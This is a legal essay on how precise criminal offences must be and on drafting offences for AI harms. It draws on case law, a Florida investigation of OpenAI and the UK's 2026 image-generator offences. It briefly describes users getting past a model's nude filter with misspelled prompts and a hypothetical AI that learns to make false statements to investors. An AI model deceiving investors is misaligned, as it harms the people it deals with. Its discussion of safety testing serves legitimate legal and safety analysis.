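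Both men won because the judges required the prosecution to meet the definition of the offence. Lady Hale's point is especially useful to a modern drafter, because an offence of causing "harm to the public" might not cover a chatbot that injures many users one at a time. A drafter who wants to cover that case should say so.

### Gross negligence and the charge of circularity

In June 2000 Sean Phillips, a healthy man of 31, had a routine knee operation at Southampton General Hospital. The wound became infected. Over the next two days he had a high temperature, a racing pulse and low blood pressure, and nurses repeatedly asked for help. Blood test results that pointed to infection were on the hospital computer on the evening of 24 June, but neither of the two junior doctors responsible, Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, looked at them. Phillips died on 27 June. A jury convicted both doctors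 of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave each an 18-month suspended sentence.

The offence is still a matter of common law. The prosecution must prove that:

- the defendant owed the victim a duty of care;
- the defendant negligently broke that duty;
- the breach exposed the victim to an obvious and serious risk of death, and not merely of injury;
- the breach was a substantial cause of the death;
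- the negligence was gross.

The doctors objected to the last item. Judges traditionally told juries that negligence was gross if it was bad enough to be criminal, so a jury deciding whether the defendant had committed a crime had to ask whether his conduct was a crime. In an earlier case, *Adomako*, Lord Mackay had admitted that this involved "an element of circularity". The Law Commission had gone further in 1996, saying that the law on deaths caused by negligent omissions might not meet the Convention's standard of certainty.

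The Court of Appeal agreed that the objection would be compelling if juries could define the offence for themselves, but denied that they did. The word "criminal" was meant to make clear to jurors that ordinary carelessness, which might justify damages, was not enough. Jurors did not have to decide separately whether gross negligence was a crime, because it was one if the other ingredients of the offence were present. The Court also distinguished uncertainty about what an offence consists of, which can breach Article 7, from uncertainty about how a jury will judge the facts, which is unavoidable. Juries routinely make such judgments, for example when they decide whether someone was dishonest or drove dangerously.

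This answer is only partly convincing, because a doctor who asks beforehand how bad negligence must be to count as "gross" can still be told only that it must be very bad. *Medicine, Mistakes and Manslaughter* (2009), a Cambridge lecture, criticises gross negligence as a "catch all" concept that leaves prosecutors in medical cases to choose between manslaughter and no charge at all. But the judgment has lasted, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, quotes a 2016 decision that still draws the elements of the offence from *Misra*.

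Gross negligence manslaughter is probably certain enough because of its other elements. Someone must have died, the defendant must have been responsible for that person's safety, and the danger to life must have been obvious. The word "gross" then only separates the worst cases from the rest of a small group. This reasoning would not support an AI safety offence of "grossly negligent development" that left out the death, the duty and the obvious risk, because the open standard alone would define the crime.

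The list also satisfies the Strasbourg Court's reading of Article 7, which does not allow punishment without some personal fault. The Court of Appeal held that gross negligence was sufficient fault, even without proof of the defendant's state of mind.

### What happens when an offence fails

A US court can strike down a vague criminal statute because the Constitution guarantees due process. US courts object to vague laws for reasons similar to those of the English courts. In *Grayned v City of Rockford* (1972), which the doctors' lawyers cited in *Misra*, the US Supreme Court said that a vague law "impermissibly delegates basic policy matters to policemen, judges and juries".

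*Johnson v United States* (2015) concerned a federal law on criminals caught with guns. It replaced a maximum sentence of ten years with a minimum of fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The definition of a violent felony ended with a catch-all for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. To apply the catch-all, a judge had to ignore what Johnson had done, imagine an ordinary case of that crime, and estimate how risky it was. The Supreme Court had tried to explain the clause in four earlier cases, but now struck it down as too vague. It rejected the argument that a law is valid so long as it plainly covers some conduct.

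The Court did not object to words like "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what a defendant actually did. A drafter of an AI safety offence can use this distinction even outside America. If the crime is releasing a model that would be dangerous in the hands of a typical user, the court has to imagine that user, whereas it can examine real evidence if the crime is releasing a model after one's own tests showed a specified danger.

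American courts prefer to narrow a vague statute rather than strike it down when they can. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, was accused of scheming to deprive the company and its shareholders of "the intangible right of honest services". In *Skilling v United States* (2010) the Supreme Court saved this offence by confining it to bribes and kickbacks. Skilling had taken neither, but an appeal court later upheld his conviction on other grounds. Three justices would have struck the offence down because they thought the majority was writing a new crime.

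English courts can interpret a vague offence narrowly, as the US Supreme Court did in *Skilling*, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, as that court struck down a statutory clause in *Johnson*. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires them to read legislation compatibly with the Convention so far as possible. If that is impossible, a higher court can declare the provision incompatible, but the provision remains valid, and prosecutors can keep using the offence until ministers or Parliament change it.

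Judges have more freedom with common law offences, as *Rimmington* and *Withers* show, so a vague common law offence can be easier to get rid of than a vague statutory one. This complicates the view that statute cures vagueness. Regulations are less secure than Acts because a court can usually quash or disregard regulations that breach the Convention, unless the parent Act makes the breach unavoidable.

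Defendants charged under a vague Act must rely mainly on interpretation, as the protesters near Droitwich did. Lord Sales, who agreed with the result in that case for his own reasons, said that the presumption against punishing people under doubtful law grows stronger as the penalty becomes more severe, though other signs of Parliament's intention can outweigh it. The presumption works well when a word has two possible meanings, as "right" does, because a judge can choose the narrower one. It is less useful for "dangerous" or "seriously improper", which each have a single meaning that covers a range from mild to severe with no clear threshold.

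The drafter also cannot count on an accompanying report to supply the threshold. In the same case, the majority, led by Leggatt, refused to treat the Law Commission's view of how the words should be read as a guide to their meaning.

### When a fine counts as a punishment

A government cannot always escape these rules by having a regulator impose fines instead. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a charge is criminal using three criteria from *Engel v Netherlands* (1976), a case about military discipline: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and how severe a penalty the person risks. The Court gives the most weight to the nature of the offence. A rule is more likely to count as criminal if it aims to punish and deter and applies to people generally, rather than only to a particular group such as students or soldiers.

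Even a small fine can count as criminal. A tax surcharge of about €300 did in *Jussila v Finland* (2006), and a competition fine of €6 million did in *Menarini v Italy* (2011). On this reasoning, the largest fines under the European Union's AI Act would very probably count too. The Union is not a party to the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same guarantee.

The label still has some effect. In *Jussila* the Court said that the guarantees of a fair criminal trial need not apply in full to cases outside the traditional core of criminal law.

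### Whether anyone receives the warning

All these rules assume that a clear law warns people. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, tested this by asking residents of four American states about four rules that differ between states, such as whether a person must help a stranger in danger and whether he may use deadly force to protect property. Each state had an unusual rule on at least one of the subjects, but its residents gave much the same answers about that rule as people elsewhere. Their guesses followed their own views of what the law ought to be.

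The study covered rules that few people ever need, so it does not show that the public is ignorant of the law on theft or assault. It suggests that people get their warning from morality, and that a statute adds little where it agrees with morality. This is a particular problem for AI safety offences, because hardly anybody has a moral intuition about how much computing power is too much.

Lord Diplock said that the law must be ascertainable by the citizen, "or more realistically by a competent lawyer advising him". A large AI company has such lawyers, so under *Cantoni* it will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen its liability. Companies do still challenge the law as too vague. The Court of Appeal recorded that in 2011 Ideal Waste Paper asked a judge to halt a prosecution, arguing that the test for classifying its waste was too imprecise, and that the judge refused.

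There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on legal advice. Many of the people an AI offence might cover, including students and volunteers who publish models for free, have no lawyer. Lawyers can also explain what "dangerous" means without knowing whether a particular model fits that description. If the developers cannot find out before release what the model will do, legal advice will not make the company's guilt foreseeable, however clear the statute is.

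### How much the test leaves out

Robert Norman, an officer at Belmarsh prison, sold information to a tabloid journalist, including details of attacks on staff, plots to kill them, and a sexual relationship between an officer and a prisoner. A court convicted him in 2015 of misconduct in public office. He argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the offence was too unclear for him to have foreseen his conviction. Press Gazette noted that the Law Commission had repeatedly called the offence "outdated and unclear". In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Court found no breach of Article 7. Lepeuple explains that the Court thought his conduct was serious enough for him to have foreseen that it would be criminal. The Court also confirmed that Article 7 does not require crimes to be defined in statute.

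The Court and the Commission did not really disagree. The Court considered a prison officer who took money for secrets, which is close to the core of the offence on any view. The Commission considered everyone else the offence might reach. A person at the core usually loses an Article 7 case, but that loss is weak evidence of how the offence applies in borderline cases.

The clause invented earlier, which would punish anyone who supplies an AI system that "a reasonable person would consider" dangerous, might well survive in the same way. If the first defendant had knowingly sold a system that helped customers make nerve gas, a court would easily find that he could have foreseen his conviction. The student who had posted a copy of an ordinary model still would not know from that judgment whether the clause covered posting it.

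A clearly defined offence can still be a bad one. "A person who trains an AI model commits an offence" has a settled core and almost no grey area, leaves prosecutors nothing to interpret, and would pass every step of the courts' test. But it would also make criminals of thousands of students and hospital researchers. Drafters would see this problem at once if they asked the Commission's questions about existing offences, universal prosecution and the maximum sentence.

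## Deciding whether a new offence is needed

A drafter should first work through the checklist's question about existing offences, because a general offence may already cover the conduct. If it does not, the gap is usually identifiable, and a new offence can be limited to filling that gap.

In a hypothetical case, a British company has built an AI health assistant. Its testers report that in about one in 2,000 conversations about children's medicines, the assistant confidently recommends an adult dose, which could kill a child. The head of product reads the report and releases the assistant on schedule, unchanged. Three weeks later, a father asks the assistant about his feverish daughter and gives her the adult dose it recommends, and she dies.

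### Manslaughter by a person or by a company

Prosecutors could charge the head of product with gross negligence manslaughter, using the elements from *Misra*. The testers' report is strong evidence of an obvious and serious risk of death, and of gross negligence. Duty and causation are harder to prove.

A doctor plainly owes a patient a duty of care, but it is less clear that a manager who releases software owes one to a customer's child. The nearest authority may be *R v Evans* (2009), in which a woman gave her half-sister heroin and did not call for help when her half-sister overdosed. The Court of Appeal held that someone who helps to create a danger to life, and knows or ought to know of it, will normally have a duty to take reasonable steps to save the other person. That could describe the manager, although Evans, unlike the manager, was in the same house as the victim.

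A duty is even harder to establish when several companies build a system. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform, gives the example of a medical diagnosis system whose model, training data and surrounding software come from different suppliers. The healthcare provider probably owes the patient a duty, but it may have used the system as intended. The firm that prepared the data may have influenced the system more, but its connection to the patient is much less direct.

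On causation, the defence would argue that nobody could have predicted this particular answer. The Law Commission considers this argument using the example of a domestic robot that injures an infant for unknown reasons after passing an enormous number of tests. It discusses the robot under the civil law of negligence, where even a very small risk can be foreseeable and nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. The Commission therefore asks whether every harm done by an unpredictable system would count as foreseeable. The invented company is in a weaker position than the robot's makers because its testers had described the failure in writing, even though nobody could say which conversation would go wrong.

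A human decision can also break the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who handed over a syringe of heroin did not cause the death of the adult who chose to inject it. The father did not make an informed choice, because he believed the dose was safe. But if a user had asked the assistant how to poison his wife and then poisoned her, his decision to kill would probably break the chain, and a manslaughter charge against the head of product would fail.

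Prosecutors would also have to choose carefully what they say the manager did wrong. In *R v Broughton* (2020), a man had failed to get help for his girlfriend, who was dying after taking a drug at a music festival. An expert put her chance of surviving with prompt treatment at 90%, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because that left too much doubt about whether she would have lived. The same objection would apply to an accusation that the company should have added a filter that stops nine bad answers in ten. Prosecutors would be safer alleging that the manager should not have released the assistant at all.

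The worst gap concerns companies that do not test their systems. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown. On that reasoning, a manager who never commissions tests may be safer from a manslaughter charge than one who commissions them and ignores the results.

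The company would face a different charge. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 replaced gross negligence manslaughter for companies with a statutory offence. A company commits it if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches a duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The relevant duties include those owed when supplying goods or services, whether or not anybody pays, so a free assistant could be covered. Prosecutors must still prove duty and causation, but they do not need to show that any individual manager is guilty of manslaughter. A breach is gross if the company's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it, so failing to test might count against the company even where the manager would not be liable under *Rose*. The usual penalty is an unlimited fine.

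### Public nuisance, and helping other people's crimes

Public nuisance under section 78 avoids much of this difficulty, because creating a risk of serious harm is enough. Prosecutors could charge the head of product on the day of release, without having to prove a death or a duty of care. But the risk must be to "the public or a section of the public". The prosecution would argue that a single release endangered thousands of families at once. The defence would rely on *Rimmington* and argue that each child was endangered separately, in a different conversation. Both readings are reasonable, and a court that gives weight to the presumption in favour of the accused might well choose the second.

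The manager saw the risk, so the argument about recklessness would be about whether taking it was unreasonable. If parents who use search engines get the dose wrong more than one time in 2,000, releasing the assistant may have made children safer overall. The jury would have to compare those risks without any standard in the Act.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 may suit the case better. Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses, so far as reasonably practicable, without exposing the public to risks to health or safety. Breaching this duty is a crime even if nobody is hurt, and the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It is unclear whether the duty extends to a chatbot's advice, but a drafter proposing a new offence of releasing a dangerous system should explain why section 3 would not be enough.

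The Serious Crime Act 2007 covers people who encourage or assist crimes. Section 44 applies if they intend to encourage or assist a crime, section 45 if they believe that someone will commit a particular crime, and section 46 if they believe that someone will commit one of several crimes but don't know which. The defendant can be guilty under any of these sections even if nobody commits the crime. None of them fits the father's case, because he probably committed no crime that the company could have assisted. These sections also would not apply if a user had taken his own life, because suicide is not a crime. Encouraging suicide is a separate offence, which requires an intention to encourage or assist it.

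Suppose instead that the testers had warned that the assistant would help users to plan killings. A charge under section 44 would still fail, because under the Act foreseeing encouragement is not the same as intending it. Sections 45 and 46 require the manager to believe that a crime *will* be committed with the assistant's help, and a worry that one might be is not enough.

Yet a company with tens of millions of users may be practically certain that some of them will use its model for fraud, even if it cannot say who. Read literally, section 46 might cover that company, and perhaps every email provider too. To avoid liability, they would have to prove that they had acted reasonably. In *R v Sadique*, which concerned a supplier of chemicals that drug dealers used to dilute their products, the defence argued that section 46 was too vague to satisfy Article 7. The Court of Appeal rejected the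 argument in 2011 and upheld the conviction two years later. But that supplier's customers were drug dealers, while nearly all of a general-purpose model's users are law-abiding, so the case gives little guidance on where the limit lies for AI.

### Finding the guilty mind inside a company

An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be prosecuted, and its outputs alone don't prove what any person knew. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised. The system learns that false statements sell more investments and starts making them. Recklessly making a false statement to induce someone to invest is a crime, but no employee read the messages, and the risk of false statements may have seemed so small that it was reasonable to take. There may then be no crime, even though investors were deceived.

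Until recently, under the "directing mind and will" doctrine, a large company was guilty of most crimes requiring a mental element only if somebody at the very top had that state of mind. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a case about a price advertised in a supermarket, the House of Lords held that the branch manager was not senior enough for his fault to be Tesco's. In 2023, Parliament relaxed the doctrine by making companies liable for economic crimes, such as fraud and false accounting, committed by their senior managers. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended that rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026 (CMS, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, "the organisation also commits the offence" (section 250, quoted in Gateley, *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*).

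Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their role, not their job title. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, "senior manager" is likely to cover people who play a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are run, or who actually run them. The hypothetical head of product would very probably qualify. If she were guilty of public nuisance, the company would now be guilty too, even if its chief executive had never heard of the testers' report. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) calls this change the largest expansion of corporate criminal liability in a generation.

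Manslaughter is less straightforward. The sentence Gateley quote contains no exception for it, so if the manager were guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, the company would seem to be guilty of it too, even though the 2007 Act had abolished that offence for companies. A court may have to decide which Act prevails.

Section 250 can make a company guilty of an offence only when one of its managers is guilty of it. It would not help in the investment example, where nobody knew about the false statements. It also does not let prosecutors combine different people's knowledge. If the testers knew about the dosing errors and the managers knew only that the assistant was ready for release, perhaps no individual committed a crime. A company could reduce its risk of liability by keeping alarming test results from senior staff, which a safety law should not encourage.

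Some lawyers think fears of a liability gap are exaggerated. Matthew Lavy, a barrister who led the drafting of a statement on the current law, told the Law Gazette that in practice there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI", and that this decision usually causes the harm. He was discussing civil liability, where carelessness is often enough. For most serious crimes, prosecutors must also prove what that person knew or intended.

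### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

American prosecutors are testing existing law in a real case. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student who had used ChatGPT. A year later, after prosecutors had reviewed Ikner's conversations with the chatbot, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into its maker, OpenAI.

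The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) relies on Florida law, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. Because ChatGPT is not a person, the state must show that a human being or a company had the necessary state of mind. Florida judges ordinarily tell juries that a helper must have consciously intended the crime to happen, and it is hard to see who at OpenAI could have intended the crime under investigation.

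The state's subpoenas suggest that prosecutors are looking for such a person. They asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT employees on three dates, including the day of the shooting. Uthmeier said he wanted to find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", as Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reported. "Should have done what" describes negligence, which does not normally make someone an accomplice to murder. Uthmeier admitted he was unsure whether the company was criminally liable. OpenAI denied responsibility for the shooting and said it had given the police information about the suspect's account.

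In April Uthmeier's office extended the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The investigation was still under way in September, when CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that he would also ask for new criminal penalties. That request suggests that he does not want to rely on accomplice liability alone, but it does not prove that the old law is inadequate, since a prosecutor may simply want an easier case to prove.

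Florida has moved faster in the civil courts. On 1 June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and public nuisance, among other claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Neither negligence nor public nuisance requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended a killing. In three separate suits over the university shooting, OpenAI has argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A criminal court would probably hear a version of the first argument too.

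### Glue-sniffing kits in Glasgow

Scottish judges once dealt with a new harm more directly. In the early 1980s, children were inhaling glue fumes to get high. The *Scottish Government Yearbook 1985* (1985) records 33 deaths from solvent abuse in the United Kingdom in 1981, eleven of them in the Strathclyde region around Glasgow. No statute made it a crime to sell glue for this purpose. An MP hoped that somebody would find "an easy form of words" for an offence, and the Solicitor-General for Scotland replied that the question was "a difficult one to resolve" (Hansard, 1981).

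In November 1983 the High Court of Justiciary, Scotland's highest criminal court, rejected two Glasgow shopkeepers' objection that the charge against them described no crime known to Scots law. They had been selling children glue together with something to inhale it from, such as a plastic bag or an empty crisp packet. The police had already told them to stop, according to MDWiki's *Khaliq v HM Advocate*. Lord Emslie relied on an old principle that acts causing "real injury" are criminal "whatever their nature may be".

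The principle allowed prosecutors to act at once, while ministers were still working out how to word an offence. But it has almost no limits. Many lawful products cause real injury, and sellers cannot tell from the principle which sales a court will treat as criminal. The police had warned the shopkeepers, but a police warning cannot make conduct criminal.

Kennedy (2017), in *Declaring Crimes*, traces this kind of reasoning to the Scottish courts' "declaratory power", an eighteenth-century claim that judges could punish obviously criminal acts that nobody had prosecuted before. Critics object that the power makes the law uncertain and retrospective, and lets a few judges decide what the law should be. Lord Gill, then Scotland's most senior judge, said in 2013 that it was time to "lay the declaratory power to rest". Kennedy argues that such decisions can be legitimate if they apply general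 principles already present in the law or reflect values that the community shares. She concedes, however, that the Scottish principles may be too imprecise to give fair warning.

Her history also includes a serious mistake by judges. In 1808 the High Court refused to treat workers who combined to raise their wages as criminals, because their conduct was not depraved enough. By 1813 it had reversed that position. Parliament legalised simple combination in 1824. Henry Cockburn, an advocate in several of these cases, used the reversal to argue that courts should stay out of policy.

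His distinction is useful for AI. Almost everyone can see what is wrong with selling glue kits to children, and a prosecutor could say something similar about hiding a lethal test result from customers. People disagree about how many errors an AI medical assistant may make if it helps most people, and about whether anybody should publish a powerful model for free. If judges settle those questions one defendant at a time, they will be making the kind of decision the Scottish court made in 1813.

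### What it costs to leave the law open

English judges cannot create offences, so leaving the law open in England means relying on broad offences that already exist. The best argument for doing so is that these offences apply to a product from the day of its release, however novel it is. A new offence cannot apply to anything done before it came into force, so only existing offences can cover a death that has already happened.

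However, broad coverage does not guarantee a quick answer. Florida's accomplice law was in force at the time of the university shooting, but 17 months later prosecutors were still investigating whether it applied to OpenAI. During that time, developers could not learn from the case what to do differently. The uncertainty may make some companies more careful, but it can also lead them to test less and write less down.

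The difficulty of wording a glue-sniffing offence did not last either. In 1985 Parliament passed the Intoxicating Substances (Supply) Act for the rest of the United Kingdom. The Act made it a crime to supply a substance to someone under 18 if the supplier knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the young person was likely to inhale it to become intoxicated. A shopkeeper could read that and know when to refuse a sale. The Act came two years after *Khaliq*, and people may have died because of the delay, but it did not make sellers of other harmful products unsure whether they were committing a crime.

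The Law Commission points out that a gap in liability is not in itself a reason to legislate, because the law already leaves many harms caused by people unpunished. The father's case gives little reason to create a general offence of releasing a dangerous system, since corporate manslaughter and perhaps the 1974 Act already cover much of it. It gives a better reason to create a narrow duty to test before release and to pass serious warnings to a named senior manager. A manager could then no longer protect herself by not asking, and prosecutors would know whose knowledge they had to prove.

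## Defining a forbidden tool: AI image generators

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, passed in April 2026, added two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 that define a forbidden tool in different ways. Section 46A targets tools for making images of child sexual abuse, and section 66I targets "nudification" tools, which typically turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Neither section mentions artificial intelligence, so no court will have to decide what counts as AI.

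Section 66I has been in force since 29 June 2026. In late August the official online text of the Act still marked section 46A as not in force. Ministers set its starting date by regulations under section 255. They brought some of the Act's other offences, on pornographic images of strangulation and incest, into force on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). Later regulations may also have brought section 46A into force, so its current status is worth checking.

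### What a tool is for

Under section 46A it is a crime to make or adapt something "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping somebody to create them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply something made or adapted for that use. Section 66I covers making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply, but not possession. Someone who only keeps a nudification app on their phone does not break section 66I, but they commit a separate offence under section 66E if they use the app to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent.

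In both sections "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A website that undresses people in photographs is a service, even if its customers never download any software. Information in electronic form would include a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the small add-on files that teach an existing model to draw a particular person. It might even include a list of prompts written to make an ordinary model produce abuse images.

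The hardest words to interpret are "for use". Without safeguards, many image models could produce a nude, so both offences depend on a tool's purpose rather than its capabilities. Section 46A does not specify whose purpose counts, but the natural reading is the purpose of whoever made or adapted the tool. Courts also presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded that requirement, so prosecutors would probably have to prove that the maker intended the tool for making abuse images.

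Under section 66I, the jury must ask whether a reasonable person, looking at "all the circumstances", would think that the defendant was making or supplying the tool for use as a generator, rather than whether that was the defendant's actual purpose. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes the clause as a ban on nudification tools and traces it to an amendment by Baroness Bertin. The government tabled the clause on 23 February 2026, according to the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), and the Bill became law about nine weeks later.

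The test has the obvious advantage that the owner of a nudification website cannot escape liability by adding a notice that customers must not undress anybody without permission. It also gives the reasonable person a narrower job than clause 13 of the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, under which he makes a moral judgement about what is "seriously improper". Here, he decides what a tool is for, and he can look at its name, advertisements, training data and price list. But a developer who never intended the tool for the prohibited use can still be guilty if the jury decides that is what it is for.

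### Borrowed definitions

Neither section defines the forbidden images itself. Section 46A takes its definitions from the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The 1978 Act covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". Parliament added that phrase in 1994, and it fits the output of an AI model without amendment. The 2009 Act covers drawings and other images that do not look like photographs, if they are pornographic and "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

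"Indecent" and "disgusting" are open standards, much like the words that make the offence of outraging public decency uncertain. They cause less uncertainty here because courts have applied the 1978 Act for decades, and because few of the pictures that offenders want from these tools are borderline.

Section 66I borrows from section 66E, which had a much shorter history. Ministers brought section 66E into force on 6 February 2026, through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, less than three weeks before they proposed the section 66I offence. A "purported intimate image" must look like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. Section 66D defines "intimate state", which covers nudity and sexual acts and can extend to a person in underwear. A developer must therefore read all three sections together to learn which purposes are prohibited.

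The definition of a generator does not mention consent, so a tool designed only to let adults make fake nudes of themselves falls within section 66I, and its maker must rely on a defence. Mike Masnick (2026), on Techdirt's *nudification* page, makes a similar objection to a Minnesota law, which does not require the image to be non-consensual. He also objects that the law copied its list of "intimate parts" from the state's sexual offences code, which includes the inner thigh. That list makes sense for a crime of touching, but in a law about images it could cover a picture of a runner in shorts.

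### What the defendant must prove

Both sections contain several reverse burdens. A person charged with possessing an abuse-image generator has a defence if he proves that somebody sent it to him without his asking and that he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator also has a defence if he proves that he neither knew what it was nor had cause to suspect. People who make or adapt a generator cannot use this second defence, presumably because Parliament assumed they would know what they were making.

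The main defence to section 66I is that the defendant took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to create intimate images without consent. A company that missed even one reasonable step has not made out the defence, however many others it took.

Both sections give a defence to people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, to the intelligence agencies, and to anyone working for or assisting Ofcom, the communications regulator, on online safety. Again, the defendant must prove it. Parliament set a lower burden in section 92 of the same Act, which makes it a crime to stop somebody from reporting child abuse. A defendant there only has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A court might read the image-generator defences in the same way to protect the presumption of innocence, but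 a developer cannot count on that.

The rules for online hosts are clearer. A site that stores models uploaded by its users commits no offence if it did not know that one of them was a forbidden generator and promptly removed it on finding out. If a company commits either offence, any director or manager who consented to it or deliberately ignored it is also guilty.

The maximum sentence is five years under section 46A and three under section 66I. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months for either offence must also follow the notification rules for sex offenders.

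### Four cases

The easiest case is a man who downloads a free image model and fine-tunes it, training it further on photographs of abuse. He is guilty under section 46A once he has adapted the model, even if he never produces an image with it. His customers are guilty of possessing it. Parliament had this trade in mind. The government's factsheet on the offence mentions a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Section 66I adds nothing unless the model is also for making fake images of adults.

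Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model for advertising and illustration. Its filter blocks requests for nudes, but users soon discover that misspelled requests get past it. Some of them use the model to make abuse images, and others use it to make fake nudes of their colleagues.

The company is probably not guilty under section 46A, because it made the model for illustration. The factsheet goes further, saying that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse images. But the Act does not use the words "optimise" or "specifically", and section 46A does not require abuse images to be the tool's only or main use. The factsheet's list of what the offence forbids also omits making a generator, which the Act includes. The Supreme Court would not treat even the Law Commission's report as a guide to the meaning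 of section 78, so a factsheet is unlikely to carry much weight.

The answer under section 66I is less certain. Most people would say an illustration tool is for illustration. The prosecution would reply that the filter was so weak that the company must have been content for people to get round it, especially if nude images brought in subscribers. If the jury accepted this, the weak filter would count against the company twice, first as evidence of the tool's purpose and then as a failure to take reasonable steps.

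Three months later the company has received 400 complaints and changed nothing. Its position under section 46A is much the same, because learning how other people use a model does not alter what the company made it for. Prosecutors might have to rely instead on section 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, with the difficulties described earlier. The company's position under section 46A would be different if it retrained the model to keep the customers who wanted abuse images.

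Under section 66I the complaints matter a great deal, because they are among "all the circumstances" and the company supplies the tool afresh to each new customer. Supplying the same code could therefore be lawful in July and criminal in October. The Act does not specify how many complaints would make the supply criminal, so a jury would have to decide. If the company had published the weights for anyone to download, it could not fix the copies people already had, and a jury might conclude that it had to take the reasonable steps before release.

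A drafter could have given makers a rule like the one for hosts, making it a crime to keep supplying a tool, unchanged, for more than a stated number of days after receiving evidence that it produces the forbidden images. Lawyers could still argue about what counts as evidence and how much of a change is enough, but the maker would know when the period began.

The last case involves a safety tester who types hundreds of prompts into the company's model to see whether it will produce abuse images. She also keeps a copy of the first man's fine-tuned model to learn how he removed the safeguards. Her prompting does not break section 46A, because the company's model is not an abuse-image generator. Her copy of the fine-tuned model is one, so she would have to prove that she kept it to prevent or investigate crime. A jury might well accept this, but relying on that is a lot to ask of somebody deciding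 whether to take the job. Section 66I does not cover possession, so it would apply to her only if she adapted or supplied a tool.

### The testing exemption

The tester has a more serious problem with the older law, the 1978 Act. If one of her prompts works, she has committed the crime of making an indecent image of a child. That offence is clear, so lawyers could advise AI companies about it with confidence. Their advice stopped the companies from checking whether their own safeguards worked.

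In November 2025 the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced a solution. It cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that gets such images taken down, whose reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year. The announcement said that developers could not carry out safety testing. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, published the same day, was more careful, describing companies as either legally blocked or facing "significant legal risk". The 1978 Act already had a defence for people who needed to make an image to prevent crime, but few companies would want to rely on it before a jury.

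The Bill originally let ministers authorise tests only of child abuse image generators. The new version lets them create defences for authorised people who test any technology for its ability to produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. This includes testing whether a tool was designed to produce such images and whether an ordinary tool can be made to produce them. Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that the defence would let a company find weaknesses in its models and "design out harmful outputs", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

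The Act only gives ministers a power to create the exemption. It applies to a person once ministers have made regulations, which both Houses must approve, and have then authorised that person. Parliament has no say over individual authorisations. Ministers can attach conditions and charge fees, and the regulations can make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. Ministers can also change the list of offences to which the defence applies.

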